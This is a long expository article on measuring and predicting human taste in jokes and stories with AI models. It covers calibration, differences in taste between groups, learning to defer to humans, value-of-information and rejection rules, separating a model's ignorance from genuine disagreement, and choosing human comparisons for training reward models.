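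Like other voted labels, the crowd's ranking also hides how divided readers are. With thousands of ratings per caption, a caption that 62% of voters find funny will almost certainly rank above one that 55% find funny, even if a random reader is only slightly more likely to prefer the first.

The original ratings could support a better test, in which researchers ask a model to predict what share of voters rated each caption "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". Researchers know these shares almost exactly for captions with thousands of votes, but would have to be more careful with captions that got only a few dozen.

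### Predicting one player's choice

Models do much worse when they have to match a single person. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied et al., 2026) used records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the card they find funniest. In each of 4,947 rounds, one player had chosen from ten cards. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the same choice twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

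The language models picked the player's card between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Choosing the most popular card overall would have scored 19.1%, and a statistical model trained on players' past choices scored 19.8%. So a card's usual popularity predicted players' choices better than the language models did from reading the cards and the sentence together.

It isn't clear how far 19% is from the best a model could do. If players' tastes vary enough, even a perfect model of the average player would often predict the wrong card, and we can't tell from the records how often two players would choose the same card from the same ten.

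The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with players. Pairs of different models chose the same card 21% to 45% of the time, and each model repeated its own choice in 50% to 63% of rounds when the cards were reordered. An editor who treated several models' agreement about a joke as evidence of human taste would therefore tend to be overconfident.

The models agree partly because they share preferences that players don't have. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose cards about bodies and gross-out humour 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for players. All five models chose political cards about half as often as players did. The models also favoured certain positions in the list. Using only the cards' topics and positions, and not the sentence to be completed, the researchers correctly predicted 36% of Grok 4's choices and 17% of GPT-5.2's.

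### Moving from one audience to another

Teams that write jokes with AI also need to predict taste, because they usually generate many candidates and have to pick one. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 37 teams built systems to write jokes and to caption animated images. The jokes were in English, Spanish or Chinese, and each had to be about a news headline or include two given words. People compared the results in pairs. According to the competition's MWAHAHA results page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid annotators.

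The organisers' own entry, which gave simple prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, tied for first place in every part of the competition. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more elaborate system that tied with it in all three languages. That system wrote twelve jokes for each prompt, then used an LLM judge to choose among them by scoring surprise, specificity and other qualities that humour theorists consider important.

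The competition reported *Elo ratings*, which convert wins and losses into a score. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of d points means an expected win rate of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Šuppa and colleagues' entry scored 42 points above the simple entry in Spanish and 36 below it in English, which correspond to win rates of 56% and 45%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results give little reason to trust the judge's choices. They don't prove that the judge was poor, because even a good judge can't help much when all twelve jokes are about equally funny.

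In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) argue that choosing a joke is now harder than writing one. Their system generated 50 candidates per prompt and ranked them with a model trained on human comparisons. They hoped to adapt it to the competition's audience but couldn't use votes from the trial phase, so they relied on 2,543 comparisons from visitors to their own website, Humor Arena. The system tied for first in English and Chinese and came second in Spanish.

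They also tested how well a model trained on one audience predicted another's preferences. The three audiences were Reddit voters, paid raters recruited through the company Scale AI, and Humor Arena visitors. For each pair of jokes, a language model judged which had more of each of 17 features, such as wordplay or dark humour. A simple statistical model then learned how much each feature mattered to each audience.

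| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes was right 83% of the time on Reddit but did little better than chance for the other two audiences. If its average confidence were also 83%, it would be well calibrated on Reddit but about 32 points overconfident on Humor Arena, and the editor could not detect this from the Reddit data.

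Differences in taste explain only part of the drop, because the datasets also contain different kinds of jokes. Reddit votes also depend on how many people saw a joke, not just on how funny it was. The model trained on Scale AI's raters predicted the other two audiences better than it predicted those raters, which suggests that their choices were noisier or that the jokes in each pair were closer in funniness.

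When asked directly which joke was better, a language model scored only 32% to 41%. Reversing every answer would turn 32% into 68%, so these oddly low figures are weak evidence about how good LLM judges are in general.

A model could also try to predict which jokes will divide an audience. For *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each of 10,000 texts. Competing teams had to predict whether a text was humorous, how funny people found it, and whether it was controversial, meaning that the variance of its ratings was above a set threshold. The organisers concluded that the systems were well suited to recognising humour but that controversy was harder to predict.

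### Confidence in judgements about stories

Few tests of current models report calibration on creative-writing preferences. None of the 2026 humour studies above reports ECE, log loss or a Brier score for the model's judgements. The closest evidence on fiction is from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026), which compared a judge's confidence with that of human raters, but on which stories were similar rather than which were good.

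Each rater read three short stories written for the same prompt and decided which of two had a plot and themes closer to the third's. One person in India, one in Nigeria and GPT-5 judged each of 100 sets and gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The two people agreed on 86% of the sets, and GPT-5 agreed with a human rater 81% of the time on average.

GPT-5 gave its highest confidence, 5, on 69 of the 100 sets and agreed with the raters 92.8% of the time on these. Its overall agreement was 81%, so it must have agreed with them only about 55% of the time on the other 31 sets, which is close to guessing. Agreement was highest, at 97%, when GPT-5 and the human rater both gave a confidence of 5.

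This is much better than the earlier result for GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers and summaries, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. If GPT-5's confidence is treated as either 5 or below 5, the figures above give an AUROC of about 0.76. But a score of 4 was hardly better than a score of 2, and when GPT-5 chose 4 and the human rater was confident, agreement fell to chance. An editor therefore couldn't treat 4 out of 5 as an 80% chance of being right, and would have to measure what each score means on her own task.

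Some of the sets were also very easy. When the same AI model had written the third story and one of the two candidates, and a person had written the other candidate, the raters and GPT-5 always chose the AI's candidate. When different AI models had written the two candidates and neither had written the third story, the raters agreed with each other on about three quarters of the sets, and GPT-5 agreed with them 68% of the time. D K and Hatzel warn that keeping only high-confidence answers probably favours the easier sets.

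They chose similarity partly because it is less subjective than creativity. A judge might recognise that two stories have the same ending without knowing which one readers would enjoy more. The results therefore suggest that an LLM's stated confidence can be useful on literary texts, but they don't show that it is calibrated on matters of taste.

### Experts, crowds and users

Someone has to decide whose taste counts before checking any of these predictions. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on those users' preferences. A magazine should ask its subscribers if it wants to please them, but it might reasonably ask its cartoon editor if it wants an AI to continue its house style.

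The choice of judges can change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues asked both crowd workers and a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor to compare AI captions with human ones. They report that, in the editor's view, the AI captions were "far from great". A model trained to predict the crowd workers' judgements would learn the editor's standards only where the two agreed.

High agreement between raters doesn't show that a project has chosen the right raters. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed with one another, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Strict instructions can make a task look less subjective by getting people to apply the researchers' definition instead of their own judgement.

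### Two groups and one average

Even with the right pool, an average can hide differences in taste between groups. In the earlier example, where half the subscribers like puns, the AI might give every pun a 60% chance of being funny.

| | Share who laugh | AI's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subscribers | 60% | 60% | None |
| Subscribers who like puns | 90% | 60% | 30 points too low |
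| Other subscribers | 30% | 60% | 30 points too high |

If the editor tests the AI on 1,000 random subscribers, about 600 will laugh, and the AI will look calibrated even though its prediction is off by 30 points for each group. Collecting more ratings from the mixed pool won't reveal this error unless she also records who gave them.

Predicting 0.9 for one group and 0.3 for the other is also calibrated for the whole pool, but it lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15. Group predictions also remain useful if the readership changes. If new subscribers raise the share who like puns to 80%, the share who laugh rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. The editor can calculate this without new ratings, whereas the AI that knows only the old average will predict a share 18 points too low.

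One way to choose which groups to check is by demographics. In *Crossing the Line*, Meaney (2020) proposed collecting raters' demographic information because age and other factors affect what people find funny. Demographic categories are easy to record, but they may not predict who likes puns.

Fettach and colleagues compared the models' accuracy across gender, race, sexual orientation, political views and location, and found no evidence of large differences. Their test had limited power because half the rounds had no player ID and the rest came from only 824 players. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the groups have the same sense of humour, since a model could miss 85% of the choices in every group even if their tastes differed.

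If the editor tests twenty groups with only 50 ratings each, the model will appear badly calibrated for some of them by chance. The editor should choose the groups that matter before looking at the results, or confirm any surprising gap with new ratings.

Calibration for one person needs even more data. One reaction from Maria can't show whether a prediction of 0.9 was right. Even with her reactions to 25 jokes that the AI gave a probability of 0.9, the share she finds funny has a standard error of 6 percentage points. When a decision affects only Maria, asking her may be easier.

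### Predicting raters one at a time

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model that predicts how each person in a dataset would label a comment, rather than predicting the average label. It bases each prediction on the text and what it has learned about that person. The user chooses which groups sit on a "jury" and in what proportion. The system then draws suitable raters from the dataset, predicts their labels, and combines them into a verdict.

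Suppose an editor asks twelve subscribers to judge a pun, and a model predicts a 90% chance that each pun lover will vote "funny" and a 30% chance that each of the others will. With six pun lovers and six others, the expected number of "funny" votes is 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3 = 7.2, or 60%. With two pun lovers and ten others, it is 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 4.8, or 40%. The expected majority verdict changes from "funny" to "not funny" even though the predictions for each type of subscriber are the same.

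The labels in an ordinary dataset depend on who happened to sign up as a rater. *Jury Learning* instead lets practitioners choose a jury, meaning the mix of people whose judgements the model predicts. When content moderators and other practitioners chose juries for judging toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. A forum might, for example, give more seats to people who are often targets of abuse. Whether that is the right choice depends on the forum's purpose, so the method can't settle it.

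The predicted votes also need checking. If the model has seen only a few ratings from each person, it may predict something close to the average for everyone, so changing the jury will have little effect. The editor might then wrongly conclude that her subscribers have similar tastes. The amount of disagreement among the predicted votes also doesn't show how likely those predictions are to be wrong.

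A description of a person is a poor substitute for knowing what they have liked before. Zhou and colleagues found that personas barely helped, while a few thousand examples of the crowd's preferences helped a great deal. They didn't train a model on any one person's choices, so their results don't show how many examples a model would need to learn an individual's taste.

### Do people repeat their own judgements?

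A model can't perfectly predict someone whose answers vary from day to day. Suppose Maria finds a certain kind of joke funny 90% of the time, depending on her mood. If she rated such a joke twice without remembering her first answer, the two answers would match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always predicted "funny" would be right 90% of the time. So a model can agree with Maria more often than she agrees with herself.

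For yes-or-no ratings, the rate at which people repeat their answers puts limits on the best possible accuracy. If the rate is A, a perfect model's accuracy lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2,

assuming that the two answers are independent apart from the person's lasting taste. For A = 0.82, the range is 82% to 90%. Accuracy reaches 90% if Maria is equally changeable about every joke. It is only 82% if she always gives the same answer to some jokes and effectively tosses a coin on the rest.

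People rate films inconsistently. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked people to rate the same films on several occasions. The root mean square difference between two ratings of one film by the same person was between 0.56 and 0.82 on a five-star scale. Part of a recommender system's error therefore comes from inconsistency in the ratings.

The studies of captions, cards and stories compare people with other people or with models, so they don't give a similar figure for humour or fiction. Fettach and colleagues, for example, measured how often models repeated their choices, but had only one choice from each player in each round. The caption experts may also disagree partly because each of them would sometimes choose differently if shown the same pair again.

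Repeating the question is harder with jokes than with most ratings. A joke often depends on surprise, so a second reading may be less funny even if the reader's taste hasn't changed. If the editor asks again too soon, subscribers may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Waiting several weeks makes this less likely but gives their tastes more time to change.

Repeated ratings can show whether people differ from each other or are individually inconsistent. If 90% of pun lovers laugh at a typical pun, nine in ten may always laugh and the tenth never. The AI could then learn which people laugh and predict each person's reaction with near certainty. Or every pun lover may laugh 90% of the time, and no amount of information about them would justify a confidence above 0.9. One rating per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person rates the pun twice, their two answers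 will match every time in the first case and 82% of the time in the second.

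## When is it worth asking a human about one case?

Asking a subscriber about a joke is worthwhile if the editor expects the answer to save her more than asking costs. Decision theorists call the expected saving the "value of information". *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966.

To calculate the value, the editor works out the expected loss from the best decision she could make now. She then imagines each possible answer, updates her beliefs, and works out the expected loss from the best decision she could make after hearing it. The value of asking is

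L(now) − Σ P(answer) × L(after that answer),

where L is the expected loss and the sum runs over the possible answers. She should ask if this exceeds the cost of the answer.

An answer has no value in this sense unless it might change the editor's decision. Suppose she prints any joke that most subscribers would probably like, and the AI gives one joke a 95% chance of meeting that standard. If a "not funny" from one subscriber would only lower the chance to 85%, she will print the joke whatever the subscriber says. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this principle to test LLM agents. The agent must make a plan from incomplete records and can ask for missing facts. For each missing fact, a solver computes how much worse the plan could turn out if that fact stays hidden. The test includes facts that make no difference to the plan.

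The value of asking also depends on the stakes. An answer that raises the chance of a right decision from 70% to 90% is worth 20 cents if being right is worth $1, and $2 if being right is worth $10. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't take the stakes into account. Dong and colleagues had LLMs estimate the value of each question in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. The flight task comes closest to a judgement of taste, because the AI sees five of a user's past choices and has to predict which of three new flights the user will prefer.

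### Chow's rule

Chow's rule covers the simplest case, in which an AI either answers or rejects the item. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a rejection costs c. If the AI's top answer has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the AI should reject the item when

p ≤ 1 − c.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general version in which c can vary from item to item. If a mistake costs the editor $1 and a subscriber's reply costs 20 cents, the AI should decide for itself whenever its confidence is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold. Confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. On a yes-or-no question, the AI should never ask a subscriber if c is above 0.5, because its top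 answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) use a similar threshold for content moderation. They train a small model to estimate the probability that an LLM's decision is correct, and send the item to a reviewer if that probability is too low. In their experiments, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected mistake, so Chow's rule would accept any decision more than 36% likely to be correct.

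Their cost formula implies a much stricter threshold of 68%. It adds the cost of each mistake the system misses and also subtracts the cost of each mistake a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of review twice. When the researchers tried thresholds between 35% and 70% on held-out data, the best was consistently near 50%.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to rejecting any item of a given kind, however good the human's answer is. Bachar and colleagues likewise assume that the reviewer corrects every mistake. That is a strong assumption for hate speech, where two reviewers can reach different decisions about the same post.

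### When the human can be wrong

*Learning to defer* takes the human's errors into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, compare the AI's chance of being right about an item with the human's. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and asking is free, the AI should defer when

max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

where x is the item, Y is the right label, M is the human's answer, and the maximum is over the possible labels y. If asking costs c, the AI should defer only when its chance of being right is at most the human's chance minus c. Chow's rule is the special case in which the human's answer has the same total cost for every item, errors included.

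Suppose the AI is 70% sure of its answer, a mistake carries a loss of 1, and asking a human carries a loss of 0.1. Under Chow's rule, the AI should defer because its confidence is below 90%. If we also count the human's errors, deferring makes sense only if the human is right at least 80% of the time.

The best items to hand over are therefore not always the ones the AI is least sure about, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. If the AI is 55% sure and the human would be guessing, the AI should keep the item. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) says that an item to hand over should be ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that a human can beat the best possible prediction from the AI's data only by having information the AI lacks. For example, a doctor may have examined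 the patient, while the AI has seen only the X-ray.

Mozannar and Sontag train one model both to label items and to decide when to defer to a human. They add "defer" to the classifier's list of labels and use training items for which they know both the right label and the human's answer. The loss rewards probability on the right label, and also on "defer" if the human got the item right. Training one model for both tasks helps when training data is scarce. In a test with 2,000 photographs and a simulated human who recognised only five of ten kinds of object, the model and human together reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% when separate models predicted the label and the human's success and the more confident one decided who answered.

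Another test of the method used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The human was again simulated, and either knew the label or guessed at random. When the simulated human was less reliable on tweets in African-American English, the combined system reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with about 89.5% for the classifier alone. Comparing two separate models instead gave 92.4%.

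Deferral can make a system less fair, even if the human is fairer than the AI. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, and the gap in error rates was 0.226. The simulated human's gap was only 0.03 in one version of the test. But when the researchers combined the two by using whichever model was more confident, the gap was 0.449. An editor who defers some jokes to people should check the combined system's results for each group of subscribers, not just the AI's and the people's results separately.

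### When people set the standard

The tweet experiment treats each tweet as having one right label that the human either knows or doesn't. For a joke, both the right label and the value of a human answer depend on whose reaction the editor wants to predict. The table shows how often each source would be right about the 60/40 joke, assuming the AI already knows the split.

| What the editor wants to know | AI's answer | One subscriber's answer |
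|---|---|---|
| Whether most subscribers find it funny | 100% | 60% |
| Whether a random subscriber finds it funny | 60% | 52%, if she asks a different random subscriber |
| Whether Maria finds it funny | 60% | 100%, if she asks Maria and Maria is consistent |

The 52% is the chance that two random subscribers agree, 0.6² + 0.4². If a share p of subscribers choose one label and the rest choose the other, this chance is p² + (1 − p)², which is a weighted average of the two shares and so can't exceed the larger one. An AI that knows the split and picks the more popular label therefore predicts a random subscriber's label at least as well as another random subscriber would. The other subscriber has no relevant information that the AI lacks, while Maria has some, but only about herself.

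Ratings by real people also suggest that one person's answer is a noisy guide to the majority's. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people coded each text, and individual LLMs generally agreed more with the majority than with the individual coders. The difference averaged 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Learning to defer also treats the human's answer as the final decision. If the AI's estimate of how the pool splits is uncertain, the editor can instead treat the answer as evidence and use it to update that estimate. How much the answer helps then depends on how uncertain the estimate was.

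### Two jokes at 50%

Suppose the AI gives each of two jokes a 50% chance of amusing the next subscriber. One is about airline food, and the AI has good evidence that about half of subscribers find such jokes funny. The other is about beekeeping, and the AI has no idea how subscribers will react.

A *Beta distribution* can represent both beliefs. Beta(a, b) is a belief about the share of the pool that would laugh, with an average of a/(a + b). Each "funny" rating adds 1 to a, and each "not funny" rating adds 1 to b. The AI's belief about the airline joke is Beta(50, 50), which puts the share at 50%, give or take about 5 percentage points. Its belief about the beekeeping joke is Beta(1, 1), which treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

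If m is the average, one random rating is expected to reduce the variance of the belief by

m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)².

One rating reduces the variance by 0.25/101², or about 0.000025, for the airline joke and by 0.25/3², or about 0.028, for the beekeeping joke. The reduction is about 1,100 times as large for the beekeeping joke, although the AI predicts 50% for both.

What that difference is worth depends on the question the editor wants to answer.

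| Chance of being right, before and after one rating | Airline joke | Beekeeping joke |
|---|---|---|
| What most subscribers think | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| What another random subscriber thinks | 0.50 → 0.505 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| What the person she asked thinks | 0.50 → 1 | 0.50 → 1 |

If a correct call about the majority is worth $1, a rating is worth about 4 cents for the airline joke and 25 cents for the beekeeping joke. At 10 cents per rating, the editor should ask only about the beekeeping joke. The second value is about 6 times the first, far less than 1,100 times, because a large fall in variance doesn't always improve a yes-or-no decision by much.

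Several ratings can have value even when one has none. Suppose the belief about a joke is Beta(3, 1), which gives an 87.5% chance that most subscribers would laugh. One "not funny" rating changes it to Beta(3, 2), which still favours "funny", so a single rating can't change the editor's decision. Three "not funny" ratings would change it. The chance of getting all three is 5%, so buying three ratings raises her chance of being right from 87.5% to 89.1%. A method that looks only one question ahead, as Dong and colleagues' does, would calculate no gain. If the editor instead wants to estimate the share of subscribers who would laugh, and measures her loss by squared error, even one rating has some value.

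### Disagreement as a reason to ask

If the editor wants to know what Maria thinks, asking her tells them for both jokes, whether the AI's 50% comes from disagreement or ignorance. Chow's rule works well here. The most useful jokes to ask her about are the ones closest to 50/50, even if the AI knows exactly how the readership splits.

This helps explain why researchers give conflicting advice about contested items. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) recommends human review when a model's ignorance is low but the model predicts that people will disagree, because stakeholders may differ over the right label. It recommends collecting training data when ignorance is high and predicted disagreement is low. Sending contested items to a person makes sense if that person has the authority to decide, as the editor does when she chooses what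 to print, but much less sense if the reviewer is a random member of the pool.

A patient's condition is a matter of fact, but disagreement among doctors can still be a reason to ask another doctor, who may notice something the others missed. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) trains models to predict which cases doctors will disagree about, so that those patients can get a second opinion.

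The editor also has to choose whom to ask. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system for labelling images. When a model leaves several labels plausible, the system picks the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. The system beat both the model and the best individual expert on two datasets. For matters of taste, there is no such record of correct answers, so the editor should choose people whose reactions she needs. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that members of a group targeted by a possibly offensive statement often judge it differently from most raters.

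An AI can resolve some uncertainty without asking a human. If it's unsure about a joke because it doesn't recognise a football song, searching the web may be better than taking up a subscriber's time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly notes that a search can't reveal what a user wants, and that asking users for facts they may not know wastes a question.

### Can an AI tell which items it is ignorant about?

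Lail has tested a way to separate ignorance from disagreement for an LLM judge. It uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels. The method starts with the split that the judge predicts and treats it as worth a certain number of human ratings, which Lail calls *trust*. Real ratings then count on top of that:

α = λq + c,

where q is the judge's predicted split, λ is the trust, c is the number of real ratings for each label, and α is the resulting total for each label.

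Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of subscribers will find a joke funny, and the trust is 5. The prediction counts as three "funny" ratings and two "not funny" ones. If two subscribers then call the joke "not funny", the totals become three "funny" and four "not funny", and the estimate falls from 60% to 43%.

A small regression, trained on existing human ratings, estimates how much to trust each of the AI judge's predictions without retraining the judge. Its inputs include how much the prediction varies between versions of the prompt, the judge's stated confidence, and how closely the item resembles others that people have rated.

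The model then splits the uncertainty about the next rating as the variance formula did, but with entropy:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I.

H(m) is the entropy of the estimated split m, and E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement. I, the ignorance, is the average amount of information the next rating would provide about the real split. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.693 = 0.688 + 0.005 for the airline joke and 0.693 = 0.500 + 0.193 for the beekeeping joke. The jokes tie on total entropy, but ranking by I puts the beekeeping joke far ahead.

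Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their exact probabilities were known. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. Individual rolls stood in for human ratings, so a die whose sides were about equally likely represented an item that divides people. The estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the real spread of outcomes and at −0.12 with the error in the estimated probabilities. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the error and only 0.08 with the real spread, so the method largely separated disagreement from ignorance.

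The judge's stated confidence was no help. The error below is twice the distribution distance, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Information about the die | Judge's error | Stated confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge was most confident when it had no information, and its confidence was only 14.8 when its predictions were almost perfect. A deferral rule based on its confidence would leave the judge to decide on dice it had no information about and send humans many that it had right. In Lail's test, asking humans about the items with the lowest stated confidence did no better than choosing items at random. Lail's tables give two different errors for the directional descriptions.

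The dice test couldn't show whether choosing cases by ignorance leads to better decisions. When the judge had no information, it predicted equal probabilities for all three sides, so total entropy and ignorance picked out mostly the same dice. Lail therefore ran a second test on 3,113 ChaosNLI items, the sentence-inference questions with 100 ratings each. Each item started with 0 to 10 of its ratings. Lail then used each rule to choose a tenth of the items for more human ratings, and measured how much error those ratings removed in total.

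| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance (I) | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing ratings | 14.3 |
| Highest estimated value of one rating | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by entropy, which did no better than random choice. This supports the idea that a near-even predicted split isn't enough reason to ask people about an item. But choosing the items with the fewest ratings did about as well as Lail's method (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1).

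The tie happened because the regression gave almost every prediction the same weight, equal to about five ratings, so the items differed mainly in how many ratings they already had. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the method can recognise unfamiliar items. An editor would need that ability for a new batch of jokes, because the simple rule couldn't choose between jokes that have no ratings.

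The 83% figure needs some caution too. Lail's planned main comparison was between ranking by the estimated value of one rating and ranking by entropy. The first method's advantage was inconclusive, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4. Ranking by ignorance had a clearer advantage, with an interval from 1.7 to 11.9, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons. At budgets below 10%, the results were inconclusive. The study is a single-author preprint from the company Composo AI and uses one judge model and one prompt design. Until someone tests the method on items that differ more in familiarity, an editor whose jokes have uneven numbers of ratings could start with the ones that have the fewest.

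### More context or more discussion

A human's answer can also be uncertain, and there are other remedies besides asking more people the same question. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses a first round of human ratings to decide what kind of help each item needs. If individual raters are unsure, the item may need more context. If they are sure but disagree, they may need to discuss what the task means.

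To tell these cases apart, raters mark a range of acceptable scores, much as they tick every acceptable label in a response set. The average width of the ranges measures *ambiguity*. Disagreement is higher when the ranges overlap less than randomly placed ranges of the same width would. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, two people who both mark 2 to 8 are unsure but agree. If one marks 1 to 2 and the other marks 8 to 9, they disagree even though each is sure.

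Chen and Zhang tested this by having people rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. To provide context, they added example sentences to the words and showed the message each comment replied to. For deliberation, they paid small groups to discuss items and write guidelines, then gave these to new raters. One guideline was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

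Context reduced ambiguity by 21% on the most ambiguous word pairs and 26% on the most ambiguous comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% on the most disputed word pairs and 11% on the most disputed comments. These results cover only the top tenth of items, five per task. Extreme scores also tend to move back towards the average when people rate items again, which would produce some improvement even without context or guidelines. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the disputed items, and the guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the ambiguous ones.

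The wrong kind of help can increase uncertainty. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines made raters less sure of their own scores, perhaps because they drew attention to meanings that raters hadn't considered. Context can also add ambiguity, as an example sentence about a river bank did for the pair "bank" and "money". Chen and Zhang simulated giving raters context for the most ambiguous items and guidelines for the most disputed of the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement across all the items fell, but neither drop was statistically significant.

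Bachar and colleagues try to make a similar distinction without a first round of human ratings. Their LLM can label a case as having inconclusive evidence or as not covered by the policy. Senior reviewers handle the cases with inconclusive evidence, and the moderation team updates its guidelines to fill gaps in the policy. This is cheaper, but it relies on the LLM to identify why a case is difficult.

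The editor could give raters a link to the song when a joke is about a football song, and their reactions would still be their own. Guidelines are harder to justify for humour, because raters might apply them instead of reporting what they enjoy.

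## Which human labels help most when the aim is a better model or a better average?

An editor who buys labels to train a model should ask about jokes where the model's estimate of how many people will laugh is uncertain. If she wants an average, such as how often subscribers laugh at AI-written jokes, she should ask about any joke where the AI is likely to get the next subscriber's reaction wrong, even if it correctly estimates that about half of subscribers will laugh. In both cases, she should judge a label by how much it improves the model or the average, not by whether it changes a decision about one joke.

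### Choosing comparisons for training

Developers often train on comparisons. A person picks the better of two outputs, and a *reward model* learns to give each output a score that predicts such choices. In the usual form, called Bradley–Terry, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

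In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players by having people compare video clips one or two seconds long. They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons. To save human time, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

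Christiano and colleagues also tried picking pairs at random, with synthetic answers based on each task's real reward. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than random choice. They called the disagreement rule a crude approximation and thought choosing by the expected value of each answer would be better.

One possible weakness is the measure of disagreement. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favour the first option. Like any count of yes-or-no answers, this doesn't distinguish a toss-up from ignorance. If three models give one joke a 51%, 49% and 52% chance of beating another, and give 95%, 90% and 10% for a second pair, the measure is 0.22 for both pairs. Expected information gain, which the same paper considers as an alternative and Lail used to estimate ignorance, is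 about 0.0003 for the first pair and 0.36 for the second.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies the idea to language models. For each prompt, the language model generates 20 answers, and each reward model in an ensemble picks the one it scores highest. If the picks are scattered, an outside "oracle" compares two of the answers. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. For each batch, the method sets the disagreement cut-off at the point that best separates the high-disagreement prompts from the rest.

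The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers, after adjusting for length, with the number of oracle queries in brackets. Online DPO sends a pair to the oracle for every prompt. SEA is the closest earlier method.

| Model trained | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
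| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

AERO needed 30–40% fewer queries than SEA for similar or better results. Singhal and colleagues also sent the same proportion of prompts to the oracle at random, to check that the choice of prompts mattered. On the smallest Llama model, random routing did worse on average at every query budget.

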